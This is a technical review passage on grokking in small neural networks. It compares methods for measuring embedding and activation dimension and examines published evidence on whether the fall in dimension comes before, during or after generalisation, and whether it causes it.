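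The disadvantage of a Fourier test is that the researcher must already know the symmetry of the task. For example, in multiplication modulo 5, listing the nonzero numbers as powers of 2 gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3. A network could give them the coordinates 1, 0, −1, 0 in that order, which is a pure wave. In numerical order, the same coordinates are 1, 0, 0, −1, and a Fourier transform splits them evenly between two frequencies. If nobody knows a task's symmetry, a diffuse spectrum could mean either that there is no structure or that the symbols are in the wrong order.

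A sparse spectrum is also not the only sign of a solution, so Gromov measured each neuron separately. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) used a Fourier transform to find each neuron's main frequency in networks that add modulo 59. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and applied PCA to each group, which separates circles that PCA would otherwise mix.

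In the first MLP layer of both "clock" and "pizza" transformers, two components held more than 99% of a group's variance, and the points filled a disc. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side rather than summed, four components held about 25% each, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A circle has one loop and a torus has two, but a disc has none, so a search for loops in the activations could find nothing even when the embeddings form perfect circles.

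### Keeping and removing directions

A causal check can test whether a network relies on the structure it contains, which none of these measurements shows. It changes the vectors and measures the effect on test accuracy. One version keeps only the directions thought to matter, as Liu and colleagues did with principal components. If accuracy stays high, those directions are enough. The other version removes them, as Nanda and colleagues did with the key frequencies in later layers. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends on them.

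The two versions can give different results when a network stores its solution redundantly. In Rangamani's recurrent network, removing any one of the six circles hardly affected accuracy, although the network depended on the six together. Removing directions also gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which can cause errors by itself. Removing the same number of random directions is a suitable control. Ten random directions out of the 52 that 53 embeddings can span hold about 19% of the variance on average, so it's also worth removing other directions that hold as much variance as the ones under test.

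Accuracy after such a change depends on which examples the researcher tests. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that the second layer's attention compares by keeping only the strongest directions in a sample of training sequences.

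With four of these directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new sequences whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Even with eight directions, it failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The strongest directions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which were enough only for familiar patterns.

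A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced each position to attend only to its highest-scoring match, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original on more deeply nested inputs.

Similar gaps appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention matched the original less well on programming languages that were not in the training data. The match was worst when simplifying a single part of the attention mechanism that helps copy earlier words. This reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages.

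Modular addition is less prone to this problem. The embedding matrix covers every symbol, so PCA leaves none out, and the test sums are drawn at random from the same table as the training sums. But accuracy must be measured on the test sums, because a small set of directions that reproduces a network's answers on its training sums may leave out directions the network needs for the test sums.

The tests compare as follows:

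| Test | Assumes | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Neighbouring points are scattered at random | Low dimension, even on curved surfaces | Order of the symbols; evenly spaced circles |
| Persistent homology | Noise doesn't dominate the distances | Loops of any shape, without labels | Order of the symbols; faint loops; several circles at once |
| Fourier sparsity | The task's symmetry is known | Faint waves and their frequencies | Other kinds of structure; solutions that use every frequency |
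| Keeping only some directions | The test examples are representative | Whether those directions are enough | Whether the network could manage without them |
| Removing some directions | Later layers can handle the altered vectors | Whether the network needs those directions | Directions with a redundant copy elsewhere |

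## Does the dimension fall before, during or after generalisation?

Published studies support all three answers, partly because a fall in dimension takes time and researchers date it differently. Suppose that the effective dimension of a network's embeddings falls steadily from 50 at step 8,000 to 10 at step 20,000, and that test accuracy passes 90% at step 14,000. This single run gives three answers:

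| Event | Step | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The fall begins | 8,000 | 6,000 steps before generalisation |
| The fall is half complete | 14,000 | At generalisation |
| The fall is 90% complete | 18,800 | 4,800 steps after generalisation |

Studies also differ in whether they measure the embeddings, the hidden activations or other weights, which need not change together.

### The solution forms before test accuracy rises

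The clearest evidence of early structure comes from the modulo-113 transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, whose final solution uses five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on those frequencies throughout training, by altering its output scores in two ways:

- The restricted loss keeps the key frequencies and removes all the others. It falls when the key frequencies alone start to give good answers.
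- The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps the others, on the training sums only. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. The excluded loss therefore rises when the network switches from memorised answers to addition by rotation.

The two losses divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
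|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit, the part of the network that carries out the addition, formed over thousands of epochs in which the test loss barely changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay in the test loss falling to memorised answers, which remained in the network until weight decay removed them during cleanup.

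Both losses depend on the frequencies of the finished network, so they can reveal the early circuit only after training. Neither measures dimension. The closest measure in the paper is the Gini coefficient of the embeddings, which rises as the embeddings concentrate on fewer frequencies. It rose sharply during cleanup. In this run, the solution formed before generalisation, but the embeddings apparently narrowed to a few directions mostly while the test loss was falling.

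In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) looked for order in the embeddings early in training. They trained an MLP on half of the modulo-53 addition table and plotted a 53 × 53 grid of the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them). If the embeddings lie on circles, the similarity of *i* and *j* depends only on *i* − *j*, so the grid has diagonal bands. Unlike a PCA plot of two components, the grid can show the effect of several circles at once.

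Faint bands appeared by epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum, and were clearer at epoch 450. Whether they came before generalisation depends on when generalisation began. Salah and Yevick write that the bands are visible long before grokking, but also that the clearer bands coincide with the first growth in test accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, test accuracy starts to increase only after about 1,000 epochs. The evidence is four grids judged by eye, so it can't establish the order more precisely.

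### Early falls in hidden activations

Two preprints from 2026 report that the dimension of the hidden activations falls before generalisation. Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the modulo-97 addition table. Every 200 steps, they calculated the normalised spectral entropy of the final hidden activations for 512 training examples. The ten runs reached 99% test accuracy after 14,360 steps on average.

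They report that the entropy fell below a threshold of 0.609 in every run, on average 1,020 steps before generalisation. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step. When they repeated the experiment with five runs, three still had a higher entropy than this at that step (0.617, 0.621 and 0.654).

The event that came 1,020 steps early was a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. That is roughly four times the average rate of decline up to the grokking step, so it marks an acceleration of an existing decline. In the five repeat runs, entropy started falling at around step 200.

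The fall continued after generalisation, by 6.4%. In a layer of 128 neurons, the average entropies correspond to an effective dimension of about 44 at the start, 19 at the grokking step and 16 at the end. So nearly nine-tenths of the fall in dimension came before the networks generalised.

The early warning was less reliable on another task, composing permutations of five objects. The rapid drop came before generalisation in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues suggest that the other five generalised too quickly for the 1,000-step window to detect the drop.

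In the five repeat runs, they also measured how closely the ten leading principal components of the activations matched waves in the sum *a* + *b*. The average correlation rose from 0.12, roughly chance level, to 0.25 by step 200 and 0.62 at the grokking step, then levelled off. Some of the early rise may reflect memorisation. The 512 examples came from the training set, which the network soon answered correctly, so its final activations had to vary with the answer in some way.

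Kazanskii reports a much longer lead in an MLP with layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each activation vector to a standard mean and variance. The participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer fell below half its initial value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the networks generalised only after 250,000 to 500,000. Four of the five baseline runs grokked.

The gap is so long that the two dates may not belong to the same transition. The initial value comes from an untrained network, so the participation ratio could halve because of memorisation or some other early change. Kazanskii also says the dimension stays high for most of training and collapses sharply near the grokking transition. Both descriptions can be correct only if the dimension fell at least twice or recovered after the first fall. The later fall would then count as happening during generalisation.

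The accuracy threshold also lengthens the measured lead of the fall in dimension over generalisation. Kazanskii dates grokking to the point where test accuracy exceeds 99.9% of training accuracy for ten evaluations in a row. A network that climbs slowly from 90% to nearly 100% would count as generalising much earlier under the 90% threshold that other studies use.

### Falls that coincide with generalisation

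The strongest claim that the two events coincide comes from research on weight matrices. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with settings similar to those of Nanda and colleagues. They tracked the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. They write that the sudden drop in test loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior".

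This result covers only the onset of the fall, which may continue long afterwards. Yunis and colleagues also don't give the lag in steps. Their measure, which they call normalised effective rank, is hard to compare with others because they divide the entropy of the singular values, rather than its exponential, by the rank of the matrix. A matrix with 128 equal singular values uses all its directions equally, but would score only log(128)/128, or 0.038. The measure can therefore show when a matrix changes, but not what share of its directions it uses.

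They also found that before this, early in training, the singular directions of the embedding matrix began to line up with those of the first attention matrix. The alignment started among directions of middling strength and gradually moved to the strongest ones. A PCA plot of the first two components would probably miss structure that forms this way.

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, found a similar coincidence in hidden activations. They trained MLPs with up to 12 layers on the MNIST handwritten digits, multiplying the usual starting weights by eight to produce grokking. They then counted the directions in which the variance of a layer's activations exceeded a tiny fraction of the largest variance. In the 12-layer networks, this count began to fall as test accuracy began to rise.

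With more training data, the 12-layer networks generalised in two stages. The number of directions fell from the start of training, rose during the first surge in test accuracy, and fell again during the second. Generalisation can therefore improve while the dimension rises.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, also saw the dimension rise temporarily in transformers. They trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division, with different amounts of data and weight decay, and applied TwoNN to the last layer's activations on test examples. The estimated dimension dropped suddenly when test accuracy jumped. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in the networks that generalised within 40,000 steps and 16.2 in those that did not.

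In some of the slower runs, such as one trained on 15% of the table with weight decay of 0.01, the dimension spiked as test accuracy began to climb, then settled below its earlier level. Brown and colleagues suggest that the spike may mark the network's escape from a local minimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves. A researcher who measured the dimension only once, at the start of the climb, would wrongly conclude that generalisation had raised it.

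### Embeddings that keep compressing

The entropy curve that Liu and colleagues published in 2022 turned downwards only at generalisation, which already suggested that embeddings reach their low values after generalisation. Truong (2026), also the first author of the study that found an early fall in the dimension of activations, measured this delay in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*. Truong trained MLPs with 128-dimensional embeddings to add and multiply modulo 59, and measured what is essentially the effective dimension of the embeddings.

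Truong held the total size of the network's weights fixed during training and repeated the experiment at several sizes, with six seeds for each. The two dates were:

1. The grokking step, when median test accuracy first reached 90%.
2. The settling step, the first step after grokking at which the dimension had completed 90% of its remaining fall. The remaining fall is the difference between the value at the grokking step and the average level at the end of training.

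The median lag between grokking and the fall in dimension was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks took to generalise. At the grokking step, the dimension was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, it fell from about 50 at the grokking step to about 7.

The value of 50 is close to the score of about 46 that the approximation for random matrices gives for 59 random embeddings in 128 dimensions. By this measure, the embeddings of a network that had largely generalised looked no more structured than noise. They could still have contained faint circles, or circles at many frequencies.

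Two settings show that measuring the dimension only once during training can be misleading. At the smallest weight size, the dimension was 46 at the grokking step and 42 at the end of training, with test accuracy remaining near 99%. At the next size, the dimension was 48 at the grokking step but only 12 at the end.

Truong's results also suggest that different factors control the grokking step and the settling step. Networks with larger weights took longer to generalise, and the rank correlation between weight size and grokking step was 0.85 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. For the settling step, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.18. An earlier analysis with fewer weight sizes had given 0.95 and 0.40, so these correlations depend on which sizes Truong included.

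The long lag can't be negative, because its definition considers only steps after grokking, so only its size is informative. That size depends on how much of the fall must be complete before the dimension counts as "settled". Raising the required share from 80% to 95% increases the lag from 0.65 to 1.46 times the grokking step. Truong therefore relies on the weaker claim that the lag is always at least 10,000 steps.

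Second, holding the total weight size fixed may have lengthened the lag. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion, and rescaling the network to its previous size undoes that, so unused directions would fade only as the useful ones grew. The lag of 17,000 to 18,000 steps comes from networks with this rescaling. Embeddings also kept compressing after grokking without it. In MLPs trained with ordinary weight decay, the median dimension for addition fell from 37 at the grokking step to 18.

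Third, the dimension can change after it appears to have settled. In MLPs with weak weight decay, it was about 22 at the grokking step and stayed level for a while. Much later, it dropped to about 4 as the total size of the weights roughly doubled. A researcher who stopped during the plateau would have recorded a higher final value and a much shorter lag. Truong therefore checks whether the final level is stable, but no finite run can rule out a later fall.

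The excess was smaller in transformers. In one-layer transformers without LayerNorm, the dimension at the grokking step was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value, and the median lag was about 27,000 steps. Training was inconsistent. With fixed weight sizes, 16 of 21 runs reached 90% test accuracy, and runs with the same setting could take from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 steps.

Truong then looked for what controls the lag by measuring the share of the compression that was complete at the grokking step:

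share = (initial dimension − dimension at grokking) / (initial dimension − final dimension)

| Network | Share complete at grokking | Dimension at grokking ÷ final dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| The same transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

Adding LayerNorm alone moved most of the compression from before generalisation to after it. The experiment used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact shares.

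The reason for the effect is unknown. LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to the overall scale of its activations, and Truong suspected that this lets the network answer correctly while its embeddings are still high-dimensional. To test this explanation, Truong rescaled only the embeddings as they entered the network, and decided in advance that support would require a share below 0.40. The share was 0.90, so Truong rejected the explanation.

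Evidence of late change also comes from tasks outside arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks attention weights in networks trained on Dyck, a bracket-matching task, and SCAN, which involves translating commands into actions. The gap between the two largest singular values was small at the grokking step and kept growing long afterwards. On Dyck, it rose from 0.03 at the start to as much as 1.89, but never exceeded 0.14 in runs without weight decay. The paper concludes that the gap is a consequence of grokking, but continued weight decay alone could have produced it. The timing does show that the networks could generalise before a single direction dominated these weights.

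### Why the answers differ

The studies that disagree mostly dated different events in different parts of the network:

| Study | Measured on | Event in the dimension | Event in the test results | Timing of the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Activations | Rapid fall | 99% accuracy | 1,020 steps before |
| Kazanskii | Activations | Below half the initial value | 99.9% of training accuracy, sustained | At least 225,000 steps before |
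| Yunis and colleagues | Weight matrices | Fall begins | Loss drops | Same time |
| Fan and colleagues | Activations | Fall begins | Accuracy starts to rise | Same time |
| Brown and colleagues | Activations | Sudden fall | Accuracy jumps | Same time, sometimes after a spike |
| Truong, MLPs | Embeddings | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 90% accuracy | 17,000–18,000 steps after |
| Truong, transformers | Embeddings | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 90% accuracy | About 27,000 steps after |

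The lag Truong reports is compatible with the result from Yunis and colleagues, although Truong presents it as a correction. The dimension can start falling when the test loss drops and easily take another 10,000 steps to finish.

It is better to compare the papers by the share of the fall that was complete at grokking. This share was 0.87 for the embeddings of Truong's transformer without LayerNorm, and the average entropies reported by Truong and colleagues give about 0.88 for the hidden activations of their transformers. One paper emphasises the fall before generalisation and the other the remainder afterwards, but in both, most of the fall had happened by the time the network generalised.

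Activations can also become low-dimensional before the embeddings do, because the next layer can learn to amplify a circle in the embeddings while the embedding matrix stays the same. Suppose that a circle holds 10% of the variance of 59 embeddings and the rest is spread evenly over the other 56 directions. The effective dimension is then about 56. If the next layer's weights make the circle's two directions ten times larger relative to the others, the circle's variance grows by a factor of 100 and reaches 92% of the total. The effective dimension of the layer's output, before any nonlinear function, is then 3.5.

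Weight decay may then remove the unused parts of the embeddings more slowly. With AdamW, the training method most of these studies use, a weight that no longer affects the training loss shrinks by a factor of *e* every 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so this takes 1,000 steps. Their cleanup phase lasted 4,600 steps, long enough to shrink such a weight to 1% of its size.

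Other matrices can lose rank while the embedding matrix does not. Truong cites work by AlQuabeh and colleagues, who used very weak weight decay and found that the rank of the embedding matrix stayed largely stable while the ranks of the first layer's weights and of the product of the two matrices fell. Dimension can also rise later in training. In Schiffman's long runs, the number of important directions in the hidden activations grew after grokking.

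Measures of shape change at different times. Tang and colleagues found that loops lagged behind test accuracy in transformers, while Ruppik and colleagues found that local dimension fell as accuracy began to climb. Truong also cites a study by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well a network's Fourier components work together reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking, on average.

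Several of these results come from small experiments reported in preprints. Kazanskii's long lead comes from four successful baseline runs, and Truong's LayerNorm comparison uses a few seeds. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026), which tests a training penalty that lowers the rank of weight matrices, lists its lack of multi-seed results as a limitation. Independent replications would matter most for the LayerNorm effect, because it could explain why similar networks give opposite answers.

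### What a fair comparison would record

Truong proposes measuring rank, loops, local dimension and Fourier structure in the same run, which would remove differences in task, network and training settings. To separate the remaining explanations, such an experiment would need to:

1. Save the network every 100 or 200 steps, and continue until the measures have been level for at least as long as the network took to generalise.
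2. Calculate the effective dimension of the embeddings, the other weight matrices and each layer's activations, using the same formula and the same set of inputs throughout.
3. Measure the share of the embeddings' variance at each frequency, as well as the restricted and excluded losses, to show when the solution forms.
4. Record when test accuracy passes 50%, 90% and 99%.
5. Find when each measure has completed 10%, 50% and 90% of its fall from its peak, and what share was complete at each accuracy threshold.

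The experimenter should calculate the lags for each seed before averaging them, and compare the dimension at the grokking step with that of random matrices of the same size.

Reporting lags as multiples of 1/(ηλ) would also make it easier to compare networks with different training settings. The 1,020-step lead that Truong and colleagues found in activations is about one unit. Kazanskii's weight decay was ten times weaker at the same learning rate, so one unit is 10,000 steps, and the lead of at least 225,000 steps is at least 22 units. Weaker weight decay alone therefore can't account for the difference between the two leads. Applying both definitions of "collapse" to a single run would show how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

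## Can either occur without the other, and does one cause the other?

Generalisation and low-dimensional structure can each occur without the other. Some networks have become low-dimensional without generalising, and some networks and simpler models have generalised late without any fall in the dimension of an embedding. Cause is harder to establish. Timing alone can't show it, because weight decay could first compress a network and later make it generalise, without the compression contributing to the generalisation. Several researchers have therefore altered the dimension or the embeddings directly. Their interventions changed when networks generalised, but most also changed something else.

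### Low dimension without generalisation

Truong and colleagues trained an MLP and a one-layer transformer to add modulo 41. Both fitted their training data within 500 steps. The normalised entropy of the MLP's final hidden activations then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below 0.609, the average at which their modulo-97 transformers had generalised. If that layer had 128 neurons, like the transformer's, its effective dimension fell from about 40 to about 2. Yet the MLP's test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, while the transformer generalised after about 1,600.

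A low effective dimension in the activations is therefore not enough for generalisation. The right low-dimensional structure might still be enough, since the MLP didn't have it and so can't rule this out. The main directions of its activations never had a correlation above 0.052 with waves in the sum *a* + *b*, so the variance was concentrated in directions of little use for addition.

The MLP might also have generalised later. Four of Kazanskii's baseline MLPs grokked more than 200,000 steps after the dimension of their deepest layer had halved, so stopping them at step 80,000 would have added four more cases of collapse without generalisation. Truong and colleagues suspect that MLPs lack attention's tendency to learn Fourier features, but Gromov's and Kazanskii's MLPs did learn modular addition. Truong later cited a controlled comparison by Manir and Rupa, which found that the delays of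 transformers and MLPs differed by a factor of only 1.11 when training settings were matched. The settings may therefore explain the failure better than the architecture.

Kazanskii's MLPs also provide a simpler counterexample in the embeddings themselves. They embedded each number in only eight dimensions, so the effective dimension of the 97 embeddings could never exceed 8, yet the networks still spent hundreds of thousands of steps memorising.

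Ordinary classifiers show a related effect called neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training networks after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer activations for each class converged on that class's average, and the averages ended up equally far apart. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which neural collapse also occurred with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. It concludes that neural collapse can't indicate whether a network generalises.

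*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that activations collapsed on training data but not on test data, and that in several settings test performance was worse when activations collapsed more. But *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) points out that test accuracy can also improve while activations collapse.

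Neural collapse is not always low-dimensional. If the averages of *K* classes are equally far apart, they vary equally in *K* − 1 directions, so the effective dimension is 9 for ten classes but 96 for the 97 classes of addition modulo 97. In a layer of 128 neurons, 96 equal directions have a normalised entropy of 0.94, higher than in the grokked transformers. The random-label result is still a reason not to infer generalisation from orderly activations on training examples, but because collapse would be high-dimensional in modular addition, it is not a direct counterexample to the link between low dimension and generalisation there. Truong and colleagues also measured their transformers on test examples, and the average entropy at the grokking step was nearly the same (0.614, compared with 0.606 on training examples).

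In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that orderly embeddings are not sufficient for generalisation either, because the choice of training examples limits which unseen sums a network can answer. They measured order by the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. In transformers with more layers, this distance kept shrinking while test accuracy swung sharply. But the distance also shrinks when weight decay shortens every embedding without changing their arrangement.

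Their experiment with selected training sets is more interesting. A transformer trained on a random 30% of the modulo-97 table eventually reached 100% test accuracy. Gu and colleagues then kept every sum whose first number was between 0 and some limit out of the training set:

| First numbers left out of training | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | 89.9% |
| 0–50 | 80.1% |
| 0–60 | 33.3% |
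| 0–67 | 7.6% |

Each of these numbers could still occur as the second number in a training sum, so the network could learn an embedding for it. If the embeddings formed clean circles anyway, this would be strong evidence that structured embeddings are not enough for generalisation. Gu and colleagues don't report what these networks' embeddings looked like.

### Late generalisation without learned embeddings

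Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced delayed generalisation in a model that has neither embeddings nor hidden layers. A "teacher" multiplies random input vectors by fixed weights *T*, and a "student" learns weights *S* from examples of the teacher's output. With *D* = *S* − *T*, the losses are

training loss = *D*ᵀΣ*D* and test loss = |*D*|²

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Gradient descent shrinks *D* quickly along directions in which the training inputs vary a lot, and slowly along the others. The slow directions add little to the training loss but count fully towards the test loss, which therefore lags behind.

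Training and test loss both fall smoothly. Accuracy jumps suddenly only because Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct when its squared error is below a threshold. For example, with 1,000 input dimensions, about 1,100 training examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001, training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps by their formulas, when test accuracy is only 17%. Test accuracy reaches 95% after about 23,000 steps. With 10,000 training examples, the delay between the two shrinks to about 40 steps.

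Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of how they define accuracy, and that nothing special happens in the model at that moment. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a network has reorganised its internal vectors.

The same explanation doesn't easily extend to modular arithmetic. In the linear model, the test loss falls from the start, whereas in the division run of Power and colleagues it rose for about 100,000 steps before falling. The inputs also differ. The linear model receives vectors with a fixed, simple relation to the output, but a network trained on modular arithmetic receives arbitrary symbols and must learn how they are related before it can answer unseen problems.

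Other simple models also generalise late. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports the effect in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. Adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs lengthened the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

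Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking without a neural network on modular arithmetic itself. They used a recursive feature machine, which works in a loop:

1. Predict answers from the similarity between inputs.
2. Find the input directions that affect the predictions most.
3. Give those directions more weight when measuring similarity, and start again.

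This method learns a structure, although it has no embedding matrix trained by gradient descent. Its feature matrix consists of circulant blocks, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant block are waves, for the same reason that PCA produces waves when similarity depends only on the difference between two numbers. Mallinar and colleagues prove that these features can carry out a Fourier calculation like the one in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

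Their result therefore shows that grokking does not require a neural network, but it does not show that grokking can happen without structure. It also leaves open whether the dimension falls, since a circulant matrix can use every frequency. To find out, Truong and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of the feature matrix during training.

### Generalisation with high-dimensional embeddings

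Networks with learned embeddings provide a more direct test. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs with 128-dimensional embeddings and very weak weight decay. Truong cites this study as a case where the embedding matrix largely kept its rank while its product with the first layer's weights lost rank. That product determines the neurons' input, so the networks became lower-dimensional there rather than in the embedding matrix.

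AlquBoj and colleagues compared three training setups. The rank of the product fell in all three, but kept changing after generalisation in only one. They conclude that rank does not fully explain grokking.

Truong's MLPs with the smallest weights are a stronger counterexample. They reached about 99% test accuracy while the effective dimension of their embeddings stayed near 42, almost as high as for random embeddings. Truong treats this setting as a boundary case because accuracy never reached 100%, and excludes it from the analysis of how weight size affects the timing. But Truong identifies boundary cases partly by how little their dimension fell, so this rule can exclude networks that would count against the pattern.

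A network can therefore reach 99% test accuracy without a large fall in the effective dimension of its embeddings. Networks that use every frequency also support this conclusion. Neither case shows that a network can generalise with unstructured embeddings, because embeddings with an effective dimension of 42 could still contain faint circles that the next layer amplifies.

### Giving a network the order, or freezing its embeddings

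AlquBoj and colleagues also gave an MLP the two numbers as plain numerical values instead of embeddings. On modular addition, training and test accuracy rose together, but on modular multiplication the network did not generalise. Networks with embeddings generalised on both tasks, though only after a delay.

One explanation is that plain numbers already come in the right order for addition, so the network doesn't have to discover it. That order is of little use for multiplication, where the useful order follows the powers of a suitable number. This supports the idea that the delay is partly the time a network needs to find the structure. However, the comparison is imperfect because the network without embeddings received four input values and the one with embeddings received 512.

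When Salah and Yevick kept the embeddings fixed at their random starting values, no bands appeared in the grid of similarities and the network did not grok. AlquBoj and colleagues report a milder effect, in which frozen embeddings slowed training.

Both results suggest that learning the embeddings helps. But a solution is still possible with frozen embeddings, because the next layer can turn random vectors into circles if they have enough dimensions. A frozen network may therefore only need more time or different settings.

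In another variation, Salah and Yevick added a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, directly after the embedding layer. The network generalised much later, but the distribution of embedding values kept its two peaks, with the same distance between them. (Waves produce two peaks because they spend most of each cycle near their highest and lowest values.) Embeddings that look alike by this measure can thus occur with very different delays before generalisation.

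Raising the learning rate of the embeddings had a clearer effect. AlquBoj and colleagues set it to ten times that of the other weights, and the networks grokked considerably earlier on all four tasks. This agrees with Baek and colleagues' calculation that faster-learning embeddings favour structure over memorisation. AlquBoj and colleagues did not measure whether circles also formed earlier, so the higher rate could have helped in some other way.

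### Trying to keep the entropy high

Truong and colleagues tried to delay generalisation by preventing the entropy of the activations from falling. At every training step, they mixed each example's final activation vector with that of the next example in the batch:

mixed vector = 0.9 × own vector + 0.1 × next vector

They trained the network to give the right answer from both the original and the mixed vectors. Over ten runs, mixing delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average, compared with a baseline of 14,360. In a second experiment, they also rescaled the weights to keep their total size the same as in the baseline. Of 30 runs, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, on average 8,304 steps later than the baseline.

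The first delay is only weakly significant. Its *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, is 0.044 in the reported one-sided test. It would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that mixing speeds up grokking. The second result is much stronger (*p* = 0.00005), but Truong and colleagues report no runs with rescaling alone, so rescaling could explain part of the extra delay.

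It is also doubtful that mixing acts on the entropy directly. If the two vectors come from unrelated examples and the activations have covariance matrix Σ, the mixed vectors have covariance

0.9²Σ + 0.1²Σ = 0.82Σ

Every variance shrinks by the same factor, so the explained-variance ratios and the entropy don't change. Any effect on the entropy must therefore come through how the network learns. Mixing immediately adds noise, because the network must produce the right answer from a vector that partly represents another sum. This noise could slow learning and delay both the fall in entropy and generalisation.

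Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may also affect the gradients and the optimiser, and they don't call their evidence fully causal. A useful control would add noise of the same size but still let the entropy fall. If grokking were delayed just as much, the entropy would not be the cause.

According to Truong and colleagues, mixing kept the entropy from falling below 0.609, yet all ten networks grokked. If both results are correct, they also conflict with the same paper's claim that the entropy must fall below a threshold before a network can generalise.

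### Forcing the dimension down

Kazanskii tried to bring generalisation forward. His method adds a penalty to the training loss for every hidden layer. If μ₁, μ₂, … are the variances of the layer's activations along its principal components, largest first, the penalty is

μ_(*d*\*+1) + μ_(*d*\*+2) + …

The penalty applies to variance in all but *d*\* directions, and not to the embeddings. For addition modulo 97, Kazanskii switched it on at step 2,000 and increased it to full strength over the next 333 steps.

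The baseline MLPs took about 362,000 steps on average to grok, counting one failed run as 500,000, and the best settings of the penalty cut this to about 7,000. Starting the penalty later, at step 16,000, also worked, and the networks then grokked at about step 25,500 on average. The penalty makes these networks generalise earlier, but this doesn't establish that it does so by lowering their dimension.

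If fewer dimensions were the active ingredient, the number of free directions should matter. Kazanskii tried seven values of *d*\* in layers of 128 neurons, with ten runs each:

| Free directions (*d*\*) | Mean steps to grokking | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 | 16,300 |
| 4 | 17,600 | 20,500 |
| 8 | 15,200 | 24,300 |
| 16 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| 48 | 14,500 | 18,100 |
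| 64 | 7,000 | 1,300 |

Leaving half of the directions free worked as well as leaving 16. The tightest limits did worse on average. The solution may need more than eight directions, but the large standard deviations suggest that a few slow runs account for much of the difference. For *d*\* = 8, nine runs of about 7,000 steps and one of about 89,000 would give almost the same mean and standard deviation as those reported. A separate set of five runs with *d*\* = 8 averaged 6,700 steps. Over most of this range, having a penalty seems to matter more than how many directions it leaves free.

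The network can also reduce the penalty without lowering its effective dimension, because the penalty depends on absolute variances, not on each direction's share of the total. Halving all the activations divides the penalty by four but leaves every explained-variance ratio unchanged. LayerNorm limits this in Kazanskii's MLPs by standardising the size of each vector, but the network can still reduce the penalty by giving all the vectors a large common component, so that they differ less from their average. If that component accounts for 90% of their squared length, only 10% is left as variance, however many directions that variance occupies.

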